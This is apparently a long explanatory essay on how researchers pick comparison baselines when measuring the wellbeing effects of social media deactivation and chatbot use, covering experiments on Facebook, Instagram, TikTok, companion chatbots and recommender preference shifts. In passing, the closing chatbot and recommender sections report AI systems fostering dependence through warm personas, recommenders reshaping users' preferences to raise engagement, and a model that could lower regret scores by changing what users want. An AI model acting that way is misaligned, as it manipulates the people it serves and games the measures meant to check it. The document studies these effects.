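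Researchers without an experiment often compare people who use a platform different amounts, or follow the same people as their use changes. Allcott and colleagues also tested these methods on their data. The estimates from both missed the experimental result in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

### Stopping, never starting and nobody using

Even with a control group, "without the feed" can mean that Mira stops using the feed, that she never started, or that nobody uses it. In these invented figures, she ends the year at 6 with the feed, as before.

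| Alternative | Mira's satisfaction | Effect of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| She uses the feed, then stops near the end of the year | 4.5 | 6 − 4.5 = +1.5 |
| She never starts, but other people use it | 5 | 6 − 5 = +1 |
| Nobody uses it | 6.5 | 6 − 6.5 = −0.5 |

The 5 is the counterfactual baseline from earlier sections. If Mira stops instead, she does worse than the 5, because she misses the videos and has lost the habit of ringing her friends. If nobody uses the feed, her friends are free in the evenings, and she does better than she did with the feed. The feed is good for her by the first two comparisons and bad for her by the third.

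Most experiments on social media pay some existing users to stop, so they estimate the first effect, which can differ a lot from the second. A smoker who gives up for four weeks doesn't get the lungs of someone who never smoked. Suppose the feed has damaged Mira's concentration, which lowers her score by 1 point whether or not she opens the app. The people who quit and the people who carry on both have that loss, so it cancels out when we compare their averages. An experiment could then find no effect from a product that had made all its users worse off. The error can also go the other way. In the table, missing the feed makes it look more beneficial than it is, because someone who never started would have nothing to miss.

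### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited users through advertisements. Their main analysis covers 1,637 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for a month for $102 or less. A computer assigned some of them to deactivate and the rest to keep using Facebook.

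The people who left spent less time online, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their subjective wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the control group.

Four weeks away from Facebook also changed the preferences by which people valued it. Several weeks after the payments ended, the people who had left were still spending over a fifth less time on the Facebook app than the control group, and they asked for up to about 14% less money to leave again.

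Which of the two valuations to trust depends on the reason for that drop. People may have learned that life without Facebook was better than they had expected, in which case the later valuation is better informed. Or they may have lost the habit and wanted Facebook less without having learned anything. We can't tell which from the drop alone. Economists usually treat the amount people demand for giving up a product as a measure of its benefit to them, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that such measures may overstate it. In a differently worded abstract, Allcott, Braghieri and their co-authors describe any overvaluation as probably minor compared with the large benefit that people's valuations imply. Both can be true, since a valuation could be 14% too high and still leave a large benefit. But this correction covers only the effects of Facebook use that a month without it can reverse, and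 many participants had been using it for years.

### Six weeks before the 2020 election

The later experiment was far larger. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, placed invitations at the top of users' feeds and deactivated the accounts of people who took part. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off one of the platforms for six weeks. They offered the control group $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so that everyone would see themselves as taking part in a deactivation study. The experiment therefore compares six weeks off a platform with one week off.

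At the start and the end, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the three answers into an index. In the table, a positive number for an emotional measure means people felt better, whether happier, less depressed or less anxious.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main sample | 19,857 | 15,585 |
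| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Overall index (standard deviations) | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Happiness | +0.064 | +0.044 |
| Depression | +0.039 | +0.026 |
| Anxiety | +0.028 | +0.024 |
| Time on the platform's own app (minutes a day) | −37 | −20 |
| Time on all apps (minutes a day) | −9 | No clear change |

The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because the researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and some will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the Instagram effect did not meet the threshold they had set in advance.

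On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the people in the deactivation groups still used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control groups. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference in mood to estimate the effect of a complete break. For Facebook, being in the deactivation group closed about 87% of the gap between ordinary use and none, so a difference of 0.052 between the groups would imply an effect of 0.052 ÷ 0.87 = 0.060 for someone who stopped entirely. This figure describes people whom $150 could persuade to leave. It may not hold for those who would have refused, who may have the most to lose from leaving or the strongest habit.

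The last two rows of the table show what the alternative to each platform was. Among participants who agreed to phone tracking, other apps filled about three-quarters of the time saved on Facebook and all of the time saved on Instagram. So the Instagram experiment compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and similar activities. It doesn't show how people would have felt if they had spent those 20 minutes with friends. As with Mira and the rival company's feed, a small effect wouldn't show that Instagram was harmless.

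### How large the effect is, and for whom

These effects are small. Allcott and colleagues calculate that deactivating Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile for emotional state. The average change across both platforms and all three questions is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Deactivating Facebook produced about 22% of that improvement, and deactivating Instagram about 15%.

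The researchers located seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The average effect, weighted toward the more precise estimates, was 0.11 standard deviations, which is larger than in the 2020 experiment. The estimates ranged from 0.02, in a trial of 151 people, to 0.47, in one of 140. Estimates from trials that small can be far too high or too low, and researchers may be more likely to publish large effects. The 2020 experiment gives a much more precise estimate, but only for a particular six weeks. Its data showed no sign that politically engaged people gained more from leaving, which is weak evidence against the idea that the election explains the benefit.

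The average effect also combines groups that gained different amounts. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group by age and sex. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 gained more than younger ones. The researchers didn't plan these comparisons, and looking at enough subgroups will turn up a few striking differences by chance. The result for young women is worth testing in a new trial because many people already suspected that Instagram was worst for them.

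The sample is another reason for caution. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, of whom 673,388 clicked on the invitation and 19,857 were in the main sample. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups, such as people with less liberal views, but they could only do this for traits they had measured. If the people who responded were unusually ready for a break from Facebook, the average user might gain less from one.

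Drop-out causes a different problem because it can undo the random assignment. About 10% of the Facebook sample and 13% of the Instagram sample didn't complete the final survey, and the control groups lost about two percentage points more people than the deactivation groups. If 91% of a deactivation group and 89% of its control group respond, the extra two percentage points might all be unusually happy people, who would make deactivation look better than it is. To see how much this could matter, researchers remove the happiest people from the deactivation group until the response rates match, and recalculate the effect. They then repeat the calculation, removing the unhappiest people instead. The true effect for people who would have answered in either group should lie between the two results, provided that being assigned to the deactivation group didn't discourage anyone from answering.

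This range stayed above zero for happiness and the overall index on Facebook, but only for happiness on Instagram. For the other five outcomes, the range included the possibility that deactivation made people slightly worse off, by at most 0.010 to 0.025 standard deviations. Drop-out could therefore explain some of the smaller results, but probably not the main Facebook finding.

These experiments don't measure how much social media has contributed to the decline in young people's mental health. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, a measure of psychological distress worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. For that age group, the effect of leaving Instagram is about 17% as large, but Allcott and colleagues warn against reading this as Instagram's share of the decline. The experiment measured what happens when individuals leave for five extra weeks, which is very different from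 a whole generation joining over fifteen years.

### Habits that outlast the payment

Cutting down on social media for a few weeks can change how much people want to use it afterwards. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used a phone app to record the time about 2,000 American adults spent on social media, web browsers and YouTube. They paid a randomly chosen group to cut down for three weeks. This group spent 56 fewer minutes a day on them than the control group while the payments lasted, 19 fewer in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that.

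The effect lasted after the payments ended, which it should not have done if people judged each day's use on its own merits. This suggests that using these apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow. Preferences therefore change during a withdrawal study. Someone in her sixth week without Facebook wants different things from someone on her first day, although both have deactivated their accounts.

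The researchers also let another randomly chosen group set daily limits on their future use, without paying them to do so. This group cut its use by about 22 minutes a day. People who were content with their habits would have had no reason to restrict themselves. Using a model of habit and temptation, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

That estimate depends on which of a person's preferences we use. In Pettigrew's example, a man means to spend five minutes on social media and stays for half an hour. If we call the extra 25 minutes a failure of self-control, we are judging him by the preferences he had before he logged on. This seems reasonable, because he returns to them once he logs off. But if the habit eventually changed what he wanted at all times of day, he would stop setting limits, and by the same method we would conclude that his self-control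 had improved.

### When Facebook came to college

To measure how a product affects people who have never used it, researchers need to study its introduction. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied Facebook's expansion to American colleges, which happened in batches starting with Harvard in February 2004. They combined the opening dates for 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey carried out between 2000 and 2008.

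They couldn't simply compare students before and after Facebook arrived, for the usual reason. They couldn't just compare colleges with and without it either, because the more selective colleges got Facebook first, and the students at the earliest ones already had worse mental health. So they compared changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distress at one college rises from 10 to 13 in the year it gets Facebook, while at another college, which has to wait, it rises from 9 to 11. The estimated effect is

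(13 − 10) − (11 − 9) = 1.

This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the initial difference between the colleges and the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as a recession. It works only if distress at the first college would also have risen by 2 without Facebook, which nobody can check directly. The researchers tested whether the colleges had already been diverging before Facebook arrived, and repeated the analysis with several other statistical methods.

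"Social Media and Mental Health" (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) found that Facebook's arrival at a college raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations. This is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. Over the two and a half years studied, the effect grew the longer students had access. It was also stronger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority.

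Students who saw more of other people's parties may also have judged their own lives by a higher standard, which would be a response shift. But among the students most prone to mental illness, diagnoses of depression and the use of psychotherapy and antidepressants rose too. A response shift is less likely to explain this, though a student who starts to judge her life more harshly may be more likely to see a doctor.

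The 0.085 and the 0.060 from the 2020 experiment differ in more than whether people were starting or stopping Facebook, so the gap between them doesn't show that starting does more harm than stopping undoes. The survey didn't ask students whether they used Facebook, so the 0.085 is the effect of its arrival on everybody at the college, including those who never joined. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile, while nobody at the other colleges did. Braghieri and colleagues therefore estimate something close to the third comparison, between a community that uses the product and one where nobody does, and in their study the students without Facebook had never started using it. Facebook in 2005 also had no news feed, and its users had few similar sites to turn to.

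Braghieri and colleagues argue that their approach avoids some problems with paying people to quit. Participants in a paid experiment know what they have given up, may guess what the researchers hope to find, and may feel better because of the money. But researchers who run a paid experiment can identify who stopped and can assign people at random, which Facebook didn't do with colleges.

Neither design isolates the second comparison, in which Mira never starts but her friends do. To estimate it, researchers would have to find people who hadn't yet joined, delay a few of them at random, and leave everyone around them free to join.

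### Paying for everyone to leave

For a product that people use because their friends do, the second and third comparisons can give opposite results. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram, more than 1,000 of them according to a later policy brief (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They also asked how students would value having the other students at their college deactivate too. Because the researchers might act on the answers, students had a reason to answer honestly.

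In the study's 2023 working-paper version, users wanted to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok by themselves and $47 to leave Instagram by themselves. But on average they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

To see how both answers can come from the same person, let U(a, b) be how good a student's month is, in dollars, where a shows whether she uses TikTok and b whether the others do, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

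U(1, 1) − U(0, 1) = 59, and

U(1, 1) − U(0, 0) = −28.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U(0, 0) − U(0, 1) = 87. On these averages, being the only student without TikTok is $87 a month worse than being at a college where nobody has it. For Instagram, the figure is 47 + 10 = $57. Most of the $59 is therefore what students would pay to avoid being left out when everyone else is on TikTok, so it doesn't show that TikTok improves their lives by that much.

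Economists usually measure a product's benefit by what each buyer would pay for it if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same. Both platforms benefited students by that measure, but made them worse off once Bursztyn and colleagues included the effects on people who don't use them. They call this a product market trap, in which many people feel they have to use something they would prefer not to exist. A summary by Brookings (2026) notes that almost all the users in the sample were willing to pay for access as things stood, so a company could point to real demand even from people who wished its product didn't exist.

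Four weeks without TikTok at one college is very different from a world without TikTok. Students would have come back to it a month later, and in the meantime could have moved to another app together. Someone might also pay to remove a platform because she thinks it is bad for other people, even if it doesn't reduce her own wellbeing. The students were also predicting what the month would be like, and the researchers could check some of these predictions by actually closing the accounts at several colleges and surveying the students afterwards.

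The result is also a reason for caution in interpreting the deactivation experiments, in which most people's friends stayed on Facebook. If people who leave by themselves miss invitations, those experiments could understate how much better off people would be if everyone left. The larger effect at colleges is consistent with this, but the studies differ in too many other ways for it to be strong evidence.

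### What people would pay and how they say they feel

The payment a user would require to give up a platform and the wellbeing she reports after leaving can lead to opposite conclusions about whether leaving harmed her. For example, a participant in the 2018 experiment might have refused to give up Facebook for less than $90, accepted $102, spent four weeks away, and reported feeling slightly better than she would have with Facebook. Judged by the payment she required, leaving was a loss she valued at $90, but judged by her reported wellbeing, it benefited her even without counting the $102.

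Her two answers may be about different things. The survey measures her mood and satisfaction, but she may also value knowing the news or remembering her cousins' birthdays, even if neither cheers her up. People who left Facebook knew less about the news. A hedonist would call the $90 a mistake unless these things eventually made her life more pleasant. On a desire theory, her reported mood leaves out part of what matters to her. She may also be trapped, valuing Facebook at $90 only while her friends are there.

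Habit could be another explanation. She has used Facebook every day for years, so she values life without it according to preferences that Facebook helped to form. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, similarly argue that when someone keeps choosing the same kind of content, this may reflect a preference she already had, the influence of what she saw earlier, or both. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, separates what people do from what they want and what they value, and warns that researchers who treat the three as interchangeable risk mistaking engagement for welfare.

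If she is asked again after the four weeks, her answer will reflect somewhat different preferences, but they will still be those of someone who has used Facebook. Averages across people are also hard to interpret because some people need the money more than others. A student with $50 to last the month may accept $20 to leave an app that she values far more than a richer student who holds out for $100 does.

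Reported wellbeing avoids this problem and doesn't require people to predict how a month will go. But leaving Facebook could cause a response shift, for example by making people less inclined to compare their lives with other people's. A control group doesn't correct for that shift.

The two measures can disagree without either being wrong. The valuation shows what a current user would choose, given her habits and her friends. Her ratings show how she feels by the standards she has at the time. Neither measures how she would have judged a life with Facebook before she joined. By Mira's earlier preferences, the feed left her 2 points worse off, and a researcher could have learned those preferences only by asking her before she installed the feed.

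## What chatbot trials compare

Most social media experiments have to work with people who already use it. Researchers who study chatbots can also ask people to start talking to one, and can choose which one. A trial's result depends on what the comparison group does instead. In recent trials, comparison groups have talked to a different chatbot, watched YouTube, texted a stranger, written in a journal or sat alone doing nothing.

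### Comparing one version of a chatbot with another

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran with 981 people. Everyone had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (anything the person liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life).

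In this report, from March 2025, people who used a voice version ended the month slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics ended it slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. But these comparisons hold constant the time people spent with the chatbot, which depended on the version they had. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. If a voice keeps people talking and the extra talking makes them lonelier, holding the time constant leaves out that part of the voice's effect. The updated report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

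ChatGPT could still have affected loneliness, because the groups would also have matched if all nine versions had made people lonelier by the same amount. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because no group went without a chatbot. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the baseline includes any that developed during that week.

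### Why heavier use isn't a dose

In the updated report, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever group they were in. In the March version, they were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use.

Participants chose how long to chat, so this result can't be read like a drug trial in which patients assigned higher doses got sicker. The researchers set only a five-minute minimum, and individual averages ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes a day. The March analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which addresses the possibility that lonelier people chose longer chats. It can't account for anything that happened later in the month.

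Suppose, with invented figures, that Lea and Omar both start at 2.2 on the trial's loneliness scale, which runs from 1 to 4. In the second week, Lea's closest friend moves away. She begins talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day and ends the month at 2.8, but would have reached 3.0 without it. Omar keeps to 5 minutes a day and stays at 2.2. Heavier use is associated with 0.6 points more loneliness, although the chatbot made Lea 0.2 points less lonely than she would have been.

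In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang similarly says that the researchers are wary of people concluding that more chatbot use necessarily has bad consequences. To find out, they would have to randomly ask some people to talk for 5 minutes and others for 20, which would still only compare more use with less.

Following people for longer doesn't remove the problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. A year is a far more realistic period than a month, but people may turn to a chatbot because their friendships are already falling apart. The 63% who didn't return for the second survey may also have fared differently,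 although the study applied a statistical correction for this.

### What people do instead

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, with several other ways of spending 15 minutes. Participants rated their loneliness before and after. The last column shows the chatbot's change in loneliness minus the other activity's, so a negative number favours the chatbot.

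| Activity | People | Before | After | Change | Chatbot's change minus this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 | – |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 | +0.35 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 | −3.69 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 | −11.67 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by nearly 12 points compared with doing nothing, by about 4 compared with YouTube, and not at all compared with talking to a person. The difference from doing nothing is large partly because doing nothing made people lonelier. Participants in that group had to avoid devices, other people and pets so that they were "alone with [their] thoughts". Most people without a chatbot would not spend a quarter of an hour that way. The person in the third comparison was a stranger from the same website for paid online tasks, not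 a friend.

The figures are also rough because the groups were small and began at different levels of loneliness. The researchers left out about half of their recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, though they report that including them gives the same pattern. In a fifth group, which talked to a chatbot that posed as a human, loneliness fell by 9.87 points. But the researchers analyzed only the 37% who believed the deception, and people who find a chatbot convincing may also benefit more from talking to it.

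De Freitas and colleagues then ran a week-long study in which one group talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and another only rated their loneliness. They conclude that the companion consistently reduced loneliness over the week. The control group spent under a minute and a half a day on the study and otherwise lived as usual, which is a more natural baseline than sitting still. However, the result they call crucial is the drop in loneliness from the start to the end of each session. If a person's loneliness falls from 40 to 33 every evening and is back at 40 by the next, she gets relief seven times, which is worth having, but she is no less lonely at the end of the week.

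A longer trial with students gave a less favourable result. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how 296 first-term university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that the chatbot improved students' mood straight after each chat, but this didn't lead to a sense of belonging.

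One chatbot matched a human stranger after 15 minutes, and another did worse than a stranger after two weeks. The studies used different chatbots and different people, but the length of the comparison probably matters too. A fellow student can become someone you sit next to in a lecture, while a stranger on a website for 15 minutes offers only conversation, which a chatbot can also provide.

Other studies have used different reference states. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which college students with a companion app designed for wellness had better emotional and general wellbeing at the end than students without the app. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group chatted with Replika, a companion app, while the other played word games. Word games take up time and attention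 without providing company, so this design can separate the effect of companionship from the effect of having a daily activity. The researchers also contacted participants four weeks after the study ended to ask about their social lives and whether they had continued the daily task.

### Taking AI assistants away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used the design of the Facebook experiments. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Over the two weeks, the fourteen-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. Participants in the longer group also saw people in person more often and felt better supported, but their mood and broader wellbeing did not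 change significantly.

About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done rather than for company. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it had replaced small requests people used to make of each other, and some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas during their break. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. Only about 8% of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI for help or company, and about as many people reported little or no change in their social lives as reported an improvement.

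The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the study ended, at 0.16 standard deviations. By then both groups were free to use AI again, so this second figure measures the effect of having taken a break rather than of being without AI. People who had taken the long break said they now used AI less, but records from those who shared their ChatGPT data showed no clear difference between the groups.

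Drop-out is a bigger worry here than in the 2020 Facebook experiment, where the groups' response rates differed by about two percentage points. In this trial, 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for missing people, but these adjustments can only account for characteristics the researchers recorded. The fourteen-day group could also earn $80 for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and everyone knew how long they had gone without it. Because the effect is so small, any of these differences could have influenced the result.

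Adding a chatbot reduced loneliness in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, while removing chatbots reduced it in the trial. These results can be compatible, because a chatbot can make people feel less lonely than they would by themselves and also lead them to spend more time alone. A 15-minute experiment that keeps everyone apart from other people can detect only the first effect.

### Wanting a chatbot more and enjoying it less

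The trial that bears most directly on induced preference shifts is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five levels of "relationship-seeking" behaviour. At one extreme, the model joked, claimed experiences of its own and acted as if it cared about the relationship, and at the other it was cold and formal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either personal matters or British politics.

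After the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to a cold one.

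Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. On average, a month with a warm version increased people's wanting and reduced their liking. Parfit's addictive drug, which produces a strong desire but no pleasure, is an extreme case of this. Anyone who scores the month by participants' later preferences has to count access to an AI companion as worth more to them than before, because they now want it more. A hedonist would count each session as worth less, because it gave them less pleasure.

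Kirk and colleagues note that early excitement also fades in human relationships while attachment grows, and that people don't usually see this as a sign that a marriage has failed. They think this case is different because the feeling of being understood by the AI also fell, by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster with the warm versions. The changes are modest, though, and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect regret at the ending rather than dependence.

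Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. Both had gone up for 45%, while 23% wanted the AI more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. Some of that 23% will show this pattern by chance, since people's ratings vary from week to week. The comparison between the randomised groups is better evidence, and there about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

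The 5.8 points estimate an induced preference shift relative to a month with a cold chatbot. If the cold versions put people off AI companionship, that effect accounts for some of the 5.8 points. Few people would choose a cold chatbot, and when the researchers scored 100 existing models, the typical one from 2025 fell on the warm side of their scale. To compare a month of use with almost none, they used a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. The people who had talked to it for a month were more interested in AI companionship, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

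The choice between these reference groups also changes the result for emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on it. But people who spent the month on personal topics ended it 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who talked about politics. Compared with people who had only one session, the personal group was no worse and the politics group was 0.09 standard deviations better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity, not a direct harm. The apparent benefit of talking to a chatbot about politics is surprising, so it would be wise to replicate it in a fully randomised trial before relying on it.

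### Solitude, a friend, a therapist or another chatbot

Trials that assign an alternative answer a narrower question than most people have in mind when they ask whether chatbots make users lonely. Users would have done different things without a chatbot. Suppose, in invented figures, that a person's loneliness is 30 after an evening with a chatbot, 36 after an evening alone and 24 after an evening with a friend. If 60% of users would have been alone and the rest with a friend, the chatbot's average effect on loneliness is

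0.6 × (30 − 36) + 0.4 × (30 − 24) = −1.2,

so it makes them slightly less lonely. If only 40% would have been alone, the average effect is +1.2. The chatbot is the same in both cases, and so is the effect of each swap. A trial against solitude and a trial against friends would give −6 and +6, and neither would reveal the proportions. The trial by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to doing so, because it let people fill the gap however they liked, but it covers only people who already had an AI habit.

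None of these trials compares a chatbot with a therapist. A finding that the therapist did better would matter to someone choosing between the two, but much less to someone whose alternative to the chatbot is six months on a waiting list without treatment. No one could infer the result of such a comparison from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, because they tested a general-purpose model rather than one built for therapy.

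The most useful comparison for a chatbot's maker is often with a different design. De Freitas and colleagues compared their companion with a chatbot that showed no empathy and one that could do only simple tasks, and concluded that feeling heard was the main reason the companion reduced loneliness. A company can use a comparison like this to decide which version to release. But it can't show that any version leaves users better off, for the same reason the MIT and OpenAI trial couldn't.

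### Judging a whole course of use

Several researchers want to judge chatbots by what happens over a long period of use instead of by single replies. The largest attempt at such a test is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which took 809 criteria for good and bad behaviour from experts and existing tests. Ten AI models held six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and another AI model judged the transcripts. The ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. Human experts reviewed some of the cases, and their majority verdict matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of them.

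These percentages measure whether a model behaved as experts think it should, so the experts' criteria are a kind of normative baseline. For example, a model fails if it does a student's homework without explaining anything, whether the student would otherwise have worked it out or copied from a friend. The users in all 48,540 conversations were simulated, so the results don't show whether any real person was better or worse off. The simulated users also put pressure on the models, so a failure rate of 46.9% doesn't mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations contain harmful behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that evaluators ultimately need to connect such behaviours to outcomes in real people. Six turns are also very few for studying dependence, which developed over weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

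Anderson and colleagues, who argue for optimising language models for wellbeing, propose following up with users days or weeks later to ask about life satisfaction, regret and progress towards goals. Researchers could then train models to prefer whole conversations that led to good reports from users. Their example is a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in him. Each comforting reply is reasonable, but after weeks of them he may say he wishes he had seen the truth sooner. They also cite a study by Lennart Luettgau and others in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their wellbeing didn't improve as a result, so checking whether users take advice isn't enough to tell whether it helps them.

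A follow-up survey alone gives only a historical baseline, and the user might have felt better by then anyway. Comparing conversations with two models would give a counterfactual baseline if users were randomly assigned to the models. Anderson and colleagues want the wellbeing mode to be optional, but people who choose a chatbot that challenges them probably differ from people who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. With or without random assignment, the baseline would be another chatbot rather than a friend.

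Li and colleagues also want assessments to cover long-term use, and they say researchers have to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline. They add that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the use may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. They don't recommend a particular baseline. Ifländer and colleagues come closer to recommending one when they describe a harm in which a person's emotional responses become estranged from "her own evaluative history". This amounts to using her earlier responses as the baseline. Like scoring by earlier preferences, it could make personal growth look like harm.

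Regret has the opposite weakness, because users judge it by their later preferences. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had talked to a warm chatbot became keener on AI companionship, and a model trained to minimise regret could learn to lower it by producing the same change. The company could also ask users at the outset how much time they want to spend with an AI over the next few months, and compare their later answers with that.

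## How recommender and AI research sets a baseline for preference change

Trials can measure how a feed or chatbot changes people's preferences, but only after people have used it. Some computer scientists want to predict the change before a company releases a system, and to train systems that cause less of it. To do this, they need a baseline for the preferences themselves, such as what Mira would want by now if she had never used the feed.

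### Baselines from research on side effects

AI researchers met a similar problem with robots. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room probably won't add that it shouldn't knock over the vase. Researchers can discourage such side effects by penalising the robot for changing things that its instructions don't mention, but they have to choose a baseline to measure change against. One baseline is the starting state, meaning how things were before the robot acted. Another is inaction from the start, meaning how things would be now if the robot had never done anything. A third is inaction at each step, meaning how things would be if the robot had done everything it has done so far but then did nothing at this step.

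Suppose Nadia's interest in jazz starts at 6 out of 10. Left alone, it would fall to 5 after one week and 4 after two. A music recommender plays her a lot of jazz in the first week, which raises her interest to 9. In the second week the recommender does nothing, and her interest falls to 8.

| Baseline | Reference level in week two | Nadia's actual level | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 6 | 8 | 2 |
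| Inaction from the start | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Inaction at each step | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If the baseline is inaction at each step, the recommender has a side effect of 9 − 5 = 4 in the first week and none in the second.

The baseline also affects what a recommender would do to avoid the penalty. If the baseline were the starting state, the recommender would minimize its penalty in the second week by returning Nadia's interest to 6. With inaction from the start as the baseline, it would lower her interest to 4, and with inaction at each step, it would leave her interest at 8. If she had asked for an introduction to jazz, undoing her new enthusiasm would be perverse. But if the recommender had manipulated her into it, leaving her interest at 8 would preserve the effect of the manipulation.

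In the terms used so far, the starting state is a historical baseline, and the two kinds of inaction are do-nothing baselines that cover different periods.

### Predicting preferences under a new recommender

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ask the same question about preferences. Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products to show each user. Designers usually train them to maximise engagement, such as clicks. By that measure, a system that completely replaced a user's preferences would perform well as long as she kept clicking.

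The method represents each video as a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences at time t as a list of the same length, u_t. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives x·u_t, the video's value to her at that time.

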